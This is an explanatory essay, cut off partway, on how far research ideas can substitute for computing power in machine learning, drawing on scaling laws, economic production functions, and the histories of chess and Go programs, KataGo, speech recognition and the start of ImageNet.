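# Trading computing power for research insight in machine learning: the historical evidence

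## How ideas can stand in for computing power

Machine learning systems have improved because developers have used more computing power, or "compute", and because they have found better ways to use it, such as new model designs, better training procedures and cleaner data. Better ideas can replace some compute, but many of those ideas came from experiments that used a great deal of it. Both facts matter for any forecast of what would happen if research talent became abundant while the supply of chips stayed the same.

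### Training, compute and loss

A modern model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer feeds examples to the model, measures the error in its output and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, repeating this many times. The computing used is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training a Transformer, the design behind most current chatbots, takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Two of the six compute the model's prediction and four work out the adjustments. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

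The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of an international review of the science. A standard laptop would need about 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ operations, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the news site Transformer.

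In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor, because a program that predicts text well can also store it in less space. Later training turns the predictor into a useful assistant. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards successful attempts.

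Pretraining loss measures how well the raw model predicts text. At every position in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next; the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08, the natural logarithm of 8. Its perplexity, the same measurement on another scale, would be 8. Lower is better on both. Developers measure loss on text kept out of training, so that memorised passages do not make the result look better than it should. OpenAI, for instance, uses a fixed sample of its own computer code, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026).

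Loss is precise, but it covers only pretraining. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. It can therefore miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

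### Scaling laws

When developers train similar models with more and more compute, loss falls along a smooth curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve, usually a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + k · C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, k is a constant that depends on the method and the data, and L∞ is a floor on the loss that reflects the unpredictability of the text itself. The exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, that remaining loss forms a nearly straight line.

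Kaplan and colleagues fitted a version without a floor and found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute. With that exponent, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. Because the curve is so flat, good ideas are valuable. A change of method that lowers the loss by 5% at equal compute has the same effect as using 2.8 times as much compute.

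These numbers vary with the data and with how the fit treats the floor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) sets the floor at 1.9 and finds an exponent of 0.093 for the part above it, which means that ten times the compute removes about 19% of that part. The gain also depends on how compute is divided between parameters and data, because a model with too few parameters cannot absorb its data and one with too many remains undertrained. Finally, a scaling law is a regularity observed over a measured range, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating it as a universal theorem.

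### Saving training compute and saving experiments

AI developers use computing power to train a model and to do the research that comes before, and ideas might replace it in either use. A better training method may reach the same loss with fewer operations. In research, people usually test an idea by training trial models, and the computing power these trials use is called experiment compute. More researchers, or more able ones, might get equally far with fewer trials.

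Discussions of AI progress often don't distinguish between the compute used to train models and the compute used to run experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, notes that "compute" most often means training compute and only sometimes experiment compute, although a shortage of experiments could also hold research back.

Saving training compute does not show that researchers can do without experiments. Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 units of compute on trials to discover a method that cuts each later training run from 100 units to 10. The method replaces 90 units of training compute in every run, but that saving does not indicate whether a larger or cleverer team could have found it with 500 units of trials, or with 50.

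Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give reasonable arguments on both sides of whether extra labour can replace experiments. The extra labour can go into choosing better ideas, designing experiments more carefully and using small runs to prepare for large ones. The sceptical view is that somebody eventually has to test an idea, and that the decisive tests use a lot of compute however much thought precedes them.

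### Measuring what a better method is worth

Researchers express the value of a method in terms of compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C). If the old method reaches some result with compute C, the new method reaches the same result with C/f(C). A gain of 4 means that the new method needs a quarter of the compute.

We write the gain as a function because it may change with the size of the training run. The table compares two hypothetical methods, P and Q, with an old one. All compute is in arbitrary units.

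| Compute the old method needs | Gain from P | Compute P needs | Gain from Q | Compute Q needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 25 | 1 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2,500 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 250,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

Method P is scale-invariant and cuts the compute required by a factor of four at every size. Method Q is scale-dependent, with no benefit at the smallest size but a hundredfold reduction at the largest. A researcher who could run only the smallest test would adopt P and reject Q, and would then need 25 times as much compute at the largest size as someone using Q.

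The difference comes from the shape of the scaling curves. According to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation, a method like P shifts the curve sideways and a method like Q makes it steeper. If the old method's loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−α) and the new method's as C^(−β), setting the two losses equal gives a gain proportional to C^(1 − α/β). The gain is constant if the exponents are equal and grows with compute if β is larger than α. For Q, whose invented numbers correspond to β = 2α, it grows as the square root of C. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer has a steeper curve than an older design.

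Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain. A developer that trains with 1,000 units and method Q has an effective compute of 10,000 units, because the old method would have needed 10,000 to get the same result. Method P's gain is the same at every budget, but Q's depends on the budget, so quoting it without the budget can mislead. Suppose the developer adopts Q once and afterwards only buys more chips, raising its training budget from 100 units to 1,000 and then to 10,000. Its measured gain over the old method rises from 1 to 10 to 100 without any new ideas.

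### Researchers and experiments in one formula

For the exchange between labour and experiments, economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. One common form is

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is research effort, L is research labour (human or automated), and E is experiment compute. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily one input replaces the other, and the formula holds it constant. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to staff by about σ%.

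Suppose a is 0.5 and each input starts at one unit, so research effort is also 1. Labour then rises tenfold while experiment compute stays the same.

If labour increases tenfold and the inputs are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and the formula is a plain average, so research effort rises to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times its original level. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × E, and research effort rises to about 3.2 times its original level. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and the result is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or about 1.8. Research effort is therefore about three times as high under the first assumption as under the last, and the gap widens as labour grows further.

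| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 5.5 | 50.5 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

When σ is below 1, experiment compute becomes a bottleneck, and adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. The ceiling depends on σ. With unlimited labour, a laboratory could only double its research effort at σ = 0.5, but could raise it sixteenfold at σ = 0.8.

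Some models assume a value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between scientists and compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets it to 1, which rules out a ceiling on research output when one input grows and the other stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the records of AI laboratories and got values above and below 1, depending on how they counted experiments.

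The formula treats a FLOP of experiment compute as equally useful whatever the size of the models that the laboratory eventually trains. Whitfill and Wu also consider the number of experiments near full size, which they calculate by dividing experiment compute by training compute. If both grow tenfold, this number does not change. Laboratories can test more ideas by extrapolating from small trials. If runs at one-thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, the compute for one full-size test is enough for a thousand small ones. However, small runs do not reliably predict how a method like Q will perform at full size, so scale dependence in the methods can make experiments harder to replace.

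*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) connects research effort with results using the returns to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. With returns of 1, tripling research effort eventually triples efficiency. With returns of 0.5, tripling efficiency would take nine times the effort.

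### Why history is hard to read

In most of the historical record, compute, staff, data and ideas grew together. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year, the total stock of AI chips by about 3.3, and algorithmic efficiency in pretraining by about three. Training compute grew by a factor of four to five a year from 2010.

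It is difficult to estimate how much training compute better methods have saved. Epoch AI reviewed the estimates and concluded that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, but the error ranges run from 1.1 to 300 times. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks last long enough to support a long comparison. Several estimates also count better training data as better algorithms, or assume that all laboratories at a given date have equally good methods. Some methods also save more compute at larger scales, so gains from buying more chips can look like gains from new methods.

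Measuring σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments, poses a more basic difficulty. In the production function, tripling both labour and experiment compute triples research effort whether σ is 0.5, 1 or infinite (perfect substitutes). A period in which both inputs grow at the same pace therefore fits every value of σ equally well. Estimating σ requires cases in which the ratio of labour to compute varied, such as a laboratory with many engineers and few chips, or at least a change in their relative prices large enough to alter what laboratories bought.

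## Chess and Go: search, learning and the bitter lesson

Chess and Go have long records of both computing power and playing strength, and the best-known argument about compute in AI relies heavily on them. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argues that general methods able to use growing amounts of computation eventually far outperform methods built on human knowledge.

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if their compute were fixed, and on a fixed budget one of the few ways to improve a system is to add what people know about the problem. But over slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more compute becomes available. Sutton sees a recurring pattern in which researchers build knowledge into a system, which helps in the short term and satisfies them. Later the gains level off, and the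 built-in knowledge may even get in the way. The breakthrough then comes from people who scaled up search or learning instead. Besides chess and Go, he cites speech recognition and computer vision.

Search means working through possible courses of action, such as lines of play in a game. Learning means using data or experience to adjust a system. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem to keep improving however much compute they are given.

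The bitter lesson is a claim about which ideas last. It leaves plenty of room for new ones, since people had to invent the search and learning methods that won. Sutton wants researchers to build in methods that can discover the structure of a problem, rather than the structure they have already discovered themselves. He accepts that knowledge and computation need not conflict. In practice, though, time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale.

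Sutton's argument also depends on compute continuing to grow. If the stock of chips stopped growing, human knowledge would have a larger role by his reasoning.

### Deep Blue

A chess program cannot follow every possible game to its end, so it looks ahead through a tree of moves and replies and scores the positions at the edge of the tree with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates which side stands better. The tree grows very quickly. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn, where looking four turns ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six turns ahead takes a million.

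Alpha-beta search avoids most of this work without changing the move the program chooses. Suppose the program has found a move that keeps the game level, then tries another and finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can abandon the second move without checking the opponent's other replies. If the program always looked at the best moves first, it would have to score only about 200 of the 10,000 positions four turns ahead, and about 2,000 of the million positions six turns ahead. The saving grows from a factor of 50 in the smaller search to 500 in the larger one, so the idea is more useful to people with more compute.

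IBM's Deep Blue combined alpha-beta search with special hardware. It lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in 1997. According to Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), the 1997 machine had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips. One processor searched the top of the tree, the others searched a few levels further, and the chips searched the last levels and evaluated the positions. In the longer searches of the 1997 match, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second. In three minutes it could check every line of play to a depth of about 12 turns, and it searched selected lines more deeply.

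Speed was an early aim of the project. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls wanting to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran a thousand times faster. After the 1996 defeat, the team more than doubled the number of chips. But Campbell and colleagues write that they judged the search good enough by then and spent the vast majority of their time between the matches on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific weaknesses that had appeared against Kasparov or in test games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

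The physicist Michael Nielsen describes Deep Blue as a hybrid of massive search and expert knowledge. He cites a rule about rooks behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn. The team considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue could also use such knowledge without slowing its search, because its chips evaluated every position in a fixed time. In an ordinary program, each extra feature slows the search, so programmers have to decide whether it is worth the time.

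### Modern programs on old computers

Chess programs offer a rare chance to measure hardware and software separately, because people can run a new program on a slow machine or an old program on a fast one. The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player should score about 64% with a lead of 100 points, 76% with 200 points and 91% with 400 points. Compute in these tests means the compute a program uses while playing.

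"Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for some task but the software is not yet good enough. To measure it in chess, Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016 with no neural network, could examine. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 running on a 1994 desktop computer would have matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850, and that modern software gave the same benefit as a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute.

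A year later, Hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) replaced general processor ratings with Stockfish speeds measured on old computers. The revised result was that Stockfish 8 would have needed a personal computer from 1997 to reach the level that the PC chess programs of the time reached only around 2006. Better software was therefore equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

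The gap between Stockfish and Deep Blue looks much larger. In Hippke's tests, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level by examining roughly 100,000 positions per move. Deep Blue, at its average speed, would have examined about 23 billion in three minutes. The ratio of some 200,000 is only a rough guide, since the two programs count positions differently and ratings from different eras are not exactly comparable. The gap is partly due to Deep Blue's designers leaving out some methods for discarding unpromising lines, because early research had not convinced them that these methods were safe.

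How much a program gains from extra compute depends on how much it already has. Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302 with 17.5 million positions per move, and Hippke found that cutting its compute by a factor of 16 lowered the rating by only 97 points. When he started from 68,000 positions per move, a cut by the same factor lowered it by 899 points.

The test can also run in the other direction. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, separates progress into better software, bigger computers, and software that suits bigger computers. If a new program beats an old one on the old machine, the software is better even without modern hardware. If the old program needs enormous compute to match the new one at modern strength, part of the reason may be that programmers designed the new one for large searches. Christiano proposed running both tests,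 since a single figure for software progress mixes general improvements with adaptation to bigger computers.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested Rebel 6.0, a strong program of the 1990s, against Stockfish on a modern computer. Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which showed that Rebel was weaker but not by how much. Hippke then compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well, while good desktop processors became about eight times faster over the same period. Software improvements were therefore equivalent to about five doublings of compute, compared with about three from faster hardware.

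Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The two versions differed by 379 points on an independent rating list and by 631 in Stockfish's own tests, where versions of the same program play each other and gaps come out larger. Hippke concludes that compute explains 30–50% of the progress, which probably overstates hardware's share. The 379 and 631 points compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure software alone, and the 189 points from faster processors must be added to get the total. Hardware's share would then be between a quarter and a third. All the games were also very short, at 30 seconds or less.

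### Stockfish replaces its handwritten evaluation

Until 2020 Stockfish judged positions with a formula that experts had written by hand and adjusted through testing. Its developers then added a small neural network called NNUE. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, they trained it on millions of positions that a moderately deep search had evaluated. The design came from programs for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It suits ordinary processors because a typical move changes only part of the board and so requires recomputing only part of the network.

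Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the network cut the number of positions Stockfish examined per second by about half. The new version was still more than 80 Elo points stronger in the developers' first tests, because it evaluated each position more accurately. When the developers announced version 14, they reported that it was at least 400 points stronger than Stockfish 7 from 2016, a gain of about 80 a year. They credited part of the latest improvement to work with the team behind Leela Chess Zero, an open program based on neural networks. The developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in August 2023. By then it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*.

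| Comparison | Elo from more compute, same program | Elo from better software, same hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 with 16 times the compute, at a high level | 97 | |
| Stockfish 8 with 16 times the compute, at a very low level | 899 | |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) to Stockfish 13 (2021) | 189, from 8 times the compute | 379 to 631 |
| First neural evaluation in Stockfish (2020) | | more than 80 |
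| Stockfish 7 (2016) to Stockfish 14 (2021) | | at least 400 |

The history of Stockfish fits Sutton's prediction quite well. Its handwritten chess knowledge helped for years and then gave way to learning, while alpha-beta search survived. But besides the compute the program uses when it plays, these software gains required compute to produce training positions and test changes. In the first test of the neural evaluation, the developers played 60,000 games at ten seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. At about half a minute a game, that is roughly 500 hours on one processor core.

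Such a test takes little computing power by the standards of AI research, and this shaped how chess programmers work. Hippke explains that developers cannot play thousands of long games after every change to the code, so they mostly test in fast games and rely on the results holding in slow ones.

### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Go is harder for computers than chess. After each player has made one move, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Programmers also struggled to write a formula that evaluates Go positions well.

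In 2006 researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no such formula. The program starts from the current position and follows promising or little-explored moves down the tree. Early versions then finished the game with quick, mostly random moves and recorded who won. After thousands of repetitions, the moves that win most often stand out. Thompson and colleagues report that this brought Go programs to an advanced amateur level on a small board. The method also made extra computing power more useful, which gave developers a reason to use much more hardware. In 2008 the creators of one such program, MoGo, ran it on supercomputers.

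AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, guided this kind of search with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated who would win. The networks learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues list its hardware as 1,920 ordinary processors, 280 graphics processors (GPUs) and 48 of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). They estimate it used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, though they had to guess how many processing units each chip contained.

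AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned without human games, starting from random play. Its network guided a search, which usually found a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network then trained to imitate the search's choices and to predict the winner of each game. Each round of training made the next search stronger. Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5135, compared with 3800 for the top human player, Shin Jinseo.

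AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that its main Go run used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. This figure is for training, so it isn't directly comparable to the hardware AlphaGo used during a match.

AlphaZero is probably Sutton's best example, since it reached superhuman strength in several games with no human strategy built in. It also needed the right kind of hardware. Hippke tested Leela Chess Zero and found it coped worse with slow computers than Stockfish 8 did. On a 200 MHz Pentium, Leela would have been rated about 3000, which Stockfish 8 reached with half the compute.

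### KataGo

Other groups soon repeated DeepMind's work. Facebook's ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years, and volunteers trained Leela Zero over several years. Wu, a researcher at the trading firm Jane Street, then built KataGo. It also learned from self-play, starting from random moves, and it overtook ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type. That is about 1.4 GPU-years, roughly one-fiftieth of what ELF OpenGo used.

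Wu also compared the programs by estimating the computation in all their self-play games, which reduces the effect of differences in hardware and engineering. By this measure, ELF OpenGo again used about 50 times as much computation as KataGo, and Leela Zero about 10 times as much. KataGo won each of three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, taking 60% to 64% of the games.

To find out which changes mattered, Wu removed them one at a time in training runs of about two days. The factor in the table is how much longer training took to reach the same strength without each change.

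| Change | How it works | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed search lengths | A full search on some moves and a quick one on the rest, so that the program finishes more games | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration with pruning | The search tries some unlikely moves, then drops the wasted tries from the training data | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | The network can use information from the whole board at once | 1.60 |
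| Predicting the opponent's reply | Each position gives the network something extra to learn | 1.30 |
| Predicting ownership and score | The network learns who will hold each point on the board and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | The program receives facts such as which stones the opponent can capture by force | 1.55 |

The mixed search lengths solve a problem in AlphaZero's design. Each game produces only one result, so a network needs many games to learn who is winning. But it also needs long searches to learn good moves, and these make each game require more computation. At first KataGo ran a full search of 600 steps on a quarter of its moves and a quick search of 100 steps on the others, and trained only on the fully searched positions.

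Predicting ownership helps for a different reason. Training on who ended up holding each point corrects the network's judgment of specific parts of the board, whereas a loss alone doesn't indicate which part it misjudged.

The factors multiply to about 9.1. The four general changes contribute a combined factor of about 3.6, and the two that use knowledge of Go contribute about 2.6. Knowledge of the game therefore still helped considerably two years after AlphaZero had shown that a program could do without it.

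A factor of 9.1 leaves much of the fiftyfold saving in compute unexplained. Wu attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering and suspects that the short tests underestimated how much the changes helped. Three of the general changes, including global pooling, helped little early in training and more later. KataGo also began with a small network and enlarged it in steps. By Wu's measure, running the first network once took about one twenty-fourth as much compute as running the last, but Wu did not test how much compute starting small saved overall.

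With KataGo, Wu, a single researcher using fewer than 30 GPUs, cut the training compute for superhuman Go by more than a factor of ten. This is good evidence that a talented researcher can find large savings with modest experiments. Still, Wu lacked the resources for longer tests or an exact replication of the larger systems. KataGo also relied on findings that others had paid to establish, above all that self-play from random moves works.

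KataGo's developers went on to use more compute despite the savings. By 2022 they had trained its newest networks for the equivalent of more than 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original run, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The savings also don't automatically carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest model but cautions that chess may require dividing compute differently between finishing more games and searching more positions.

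### Trading training for search

A program can use compute to train beforehand or to search while it plays. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace a given amount of the other using Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages. Each version played every other version 1,024 times.

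Over most of the range, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points. Alternatively, it let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to the minimum of a single step. Because training happens only once while search is repeated on every move, a developer who expects a program to play many games has good reason to use more compute for training.

Jones also found that results on small boards predicted results on larger ones, and that adding more board sizes improved the predictions. Training for the whole study took about 500 GPU-hours. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in Connect Four and Pentago. These regularities let researchers learn about large runs from small ones. But Jones was predicting how one method would behave at larger sizes, and small runs remain a poor guide to choosing between methods whose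 gains depend on scale.

### Estimates across several fields

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected performance records for logic problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. Where the data allowed, Grace estimated how much of the improvement came from faster hardware and attributed the rest to algorithms. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so algorithms supplied between a third and a half of the total.

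Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs by about one handicap stone a year over three. Hardware seemed to explain about half of the progress in both games. Grace warns that the chess estimates are very noisy. In 2008, for example, a Swedish rating list switched to faster computers at about the same time as it added a much stronger program, Rybka 3, so the jump in ratings reflected both changes. Grace also thinks that such collections tend to overstate progress, because people prefer to report on problems where algorithms have improved quickly.

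Thompson, Ge and Manso give compute a larger role in their study of chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They compared performance with the logarithm of compute. In chess, with 31 observations, ten times the compute was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. In Go, with 104 observations, the gain was 246 points and compute accounted for 49% of the variation. The shares were 73–94% for weather forecasts, 85% for the oil company BP's drilling results and 87% for protein folding, though the protein folding figure is based on only five systems.

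These percentages also credit compute with gains from better software, because they come from comparing ratings with compute alone, and programs improved over the same decades as computers. In chess, compute was measured in positions examined per second, which more efficient code also raises. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this problem by crediting compute together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

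The chess trend implies that 16 times the compute should add about 290 points, but in tests at a high level of play, Stockfish 8 gained only 97. The trend describes what happened when people improved chips and programs together, so it does not predict what more chips would have achieved with the programs unchanged.

### Objections to the bitter lesson

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argues that the successful systems still depend on human ingenuity, which has moved to designing the network and training procedure and to assembling and labeling the data. For instance, people design image-recognition networks to treat an object as the same object wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks also doubts that compute will keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and worries about energy use and costs that only very large companies can afford. He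 thinks a fair comparison has to count everything a solution requires, including human effort.

Nielsen's main complaint is that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives researchers little guidance. It could mean five years or a hundred, and a hybrid like Deep Blue may be the best choice in the meantime. Nielsen offers integer factoring as a counterexample, since he thinks human understanding has contributed far more to it than faster chips have. Grace was less sure, because the largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades while computing power rose ten-thousandfold, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware. Nielsen also quotes Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, who suggests that the lesson applies mainly where people's knowledge of a subject is weak or hard to express mathematically.

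Much of Brooks's case is compatible with Sutton's. Sutton advises against building people's conclusions about chess or vision into a system, but people still have to design the system that learns, and KataGo shows how much good design helps. A commenter on Brooks's post similarly argued that both men were right and that the best systems would always combine built-in knowledge with brute force.

Compute let researchers find out which ideas worked. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If so, a researcher who had the right idea that year would have tested and rejected it. More researchers would not have helped much, because they would have seen the same result on the same machines. KataGo's improvements were easier to find, since most already showed a benefit after two days of training.

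## Speech and image recognition: from hand-built features to learned ones

Speech recognition and computer vision are Sutton's other two examples of the bitter lesson. In both fields, researchers first chose by hand which features of a sound or picture a program should use, and later let programs learn the features from examples. Data matters more in this history than in that of chess and Go, because speech and vision systems need recordings or pictures from outside, while a chess or Go program can generate its own training games.

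### Speech understanding in the 1970s

In 1971 a study group led by the computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a five-year effort to build a machine that understood connected speech instead of isolated words. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded several teams to attempt it. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* lists the targets. The machine had to handle many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with errors of meaning less than 10% of the time. It could use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

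*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) reports that Newell's group advised researchers to use more knowledge, at six levels from acoustics to meaning. Hearsay-I, which Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1972, worked this way. Its separate modules for sounds, grammar and meaning proposed and checked guesses through a shared memory. When recognising spoken chess moves, one of its tasks, the program used the board position to reject moves that made no sense. It got 7% of the words wrong in chess but 45% across a wider range of tasks.

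James Baker's Dragon system followed in 1974 and used a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats speech as the output of a process that moves through unseen states, such as the successive sounds in a word. Each move has a probability, and so does each signal a state can produce. The recogniser estimates these probabilities from recordings, then searches for the sequence of words most likely to have produced a new signal.

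Dragon represented sounds, words and grammar in a single network and searched every path through it. It got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times slower.

Harpy, the team's 1976 system, kept the single network but left out the probabilities of moving between states. It also introduced beam search, which follows only the paths that score close to the best one so far. Harpy met DARPA's targets with a 5% semantic error rate and was about ten times faster than required. The speed target was measured in instructions, so better hardware can't explain this margin. Hearsay-II, a more elaborate system of separate modules, had a 16% error rate with the same grammar and ran 2 to 20 times slower.

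Harpy relied on a good deal of hand-built knowledge, so its success was not a clear victory for statistical methods. Huang and colleagues later counted it among the hidden Markov systems, but Reddy wrote in the 1970s that it did not use the Markov model.

Reddy also explained why progress had been slow. Designers faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which gave between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The choices interacted, so researchers could judge them only inside a complete system. The team therefore built a series of throwaway systems to learn from. More careful thought could have narrowed the options, but by this account it could not have replaced testing complete systems.

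### Statistics and recorded speech

IBM developed hidden Markov methods independently. Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM's managers thought the speech group would need linguists and lent it three. Only four of the early members knew anything about speech. According to the magazine Speech Technology, the statistical approach then took 10 to 15 years to become dominant.

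Many experts were skeptical of hidden Markov models. Linguists knew that such a simple process could not generate a natural language, and AI researchers doubted it could represent grammar or meaning. Huang and colleagues answer that the model is only an approximation. If some fact about the earlier words matters, the designer can represent it with a separate hidden state.

The approach's main advantage was that it could learn from more recordings. Sphinx, a 1987 system from Carnegie Mellon, recognised continuous speech with a large vocabulary from speakers it had not been trained on, mainly because its training data came from many different people. Public bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied shared collections of recordings, and search companies later gathered far more from their users.

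Cheaper computing made these methods practical. Dragon Systems, Baker's company, spent 15 years developing its dictation program, aiming at each stage for the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. Huang and colleagues attribute its success to simpler algorithms that offered a better trade-off between computation and accuracy, rather than to algorithms that made fewer errors.

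Until about 2010, the leading speech recognition systems converted sound into hand-designed features, which discarded some of the signal, and then scored each short slice with a mixture of bell curves. Deep neural networks, which have many layers, then replaced the bell curves and reduced errors considerably. Engineers kept the surrounding hidden Markov model, so decades of earlier work remained useful. Researchers also went back to simpler representations of sound, because the networks could learn better features from them.

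Huang and colleagues regard statistical learning, supported by computing power and massive training data, as the main driver of progress. But they are looking back on a field they worked in, and they don't measure the three contributions separately.

### AlexNet

Image recognition has better measurements, thanks to a large shared test. Starting in 2006, Fei-Fei Li and her students built ImageNet by collecting pictures from the internet and paying online workers to label them. It has more than 15 million pictures in about 22,000 categories. An annual competition that began in 2010 used 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories.

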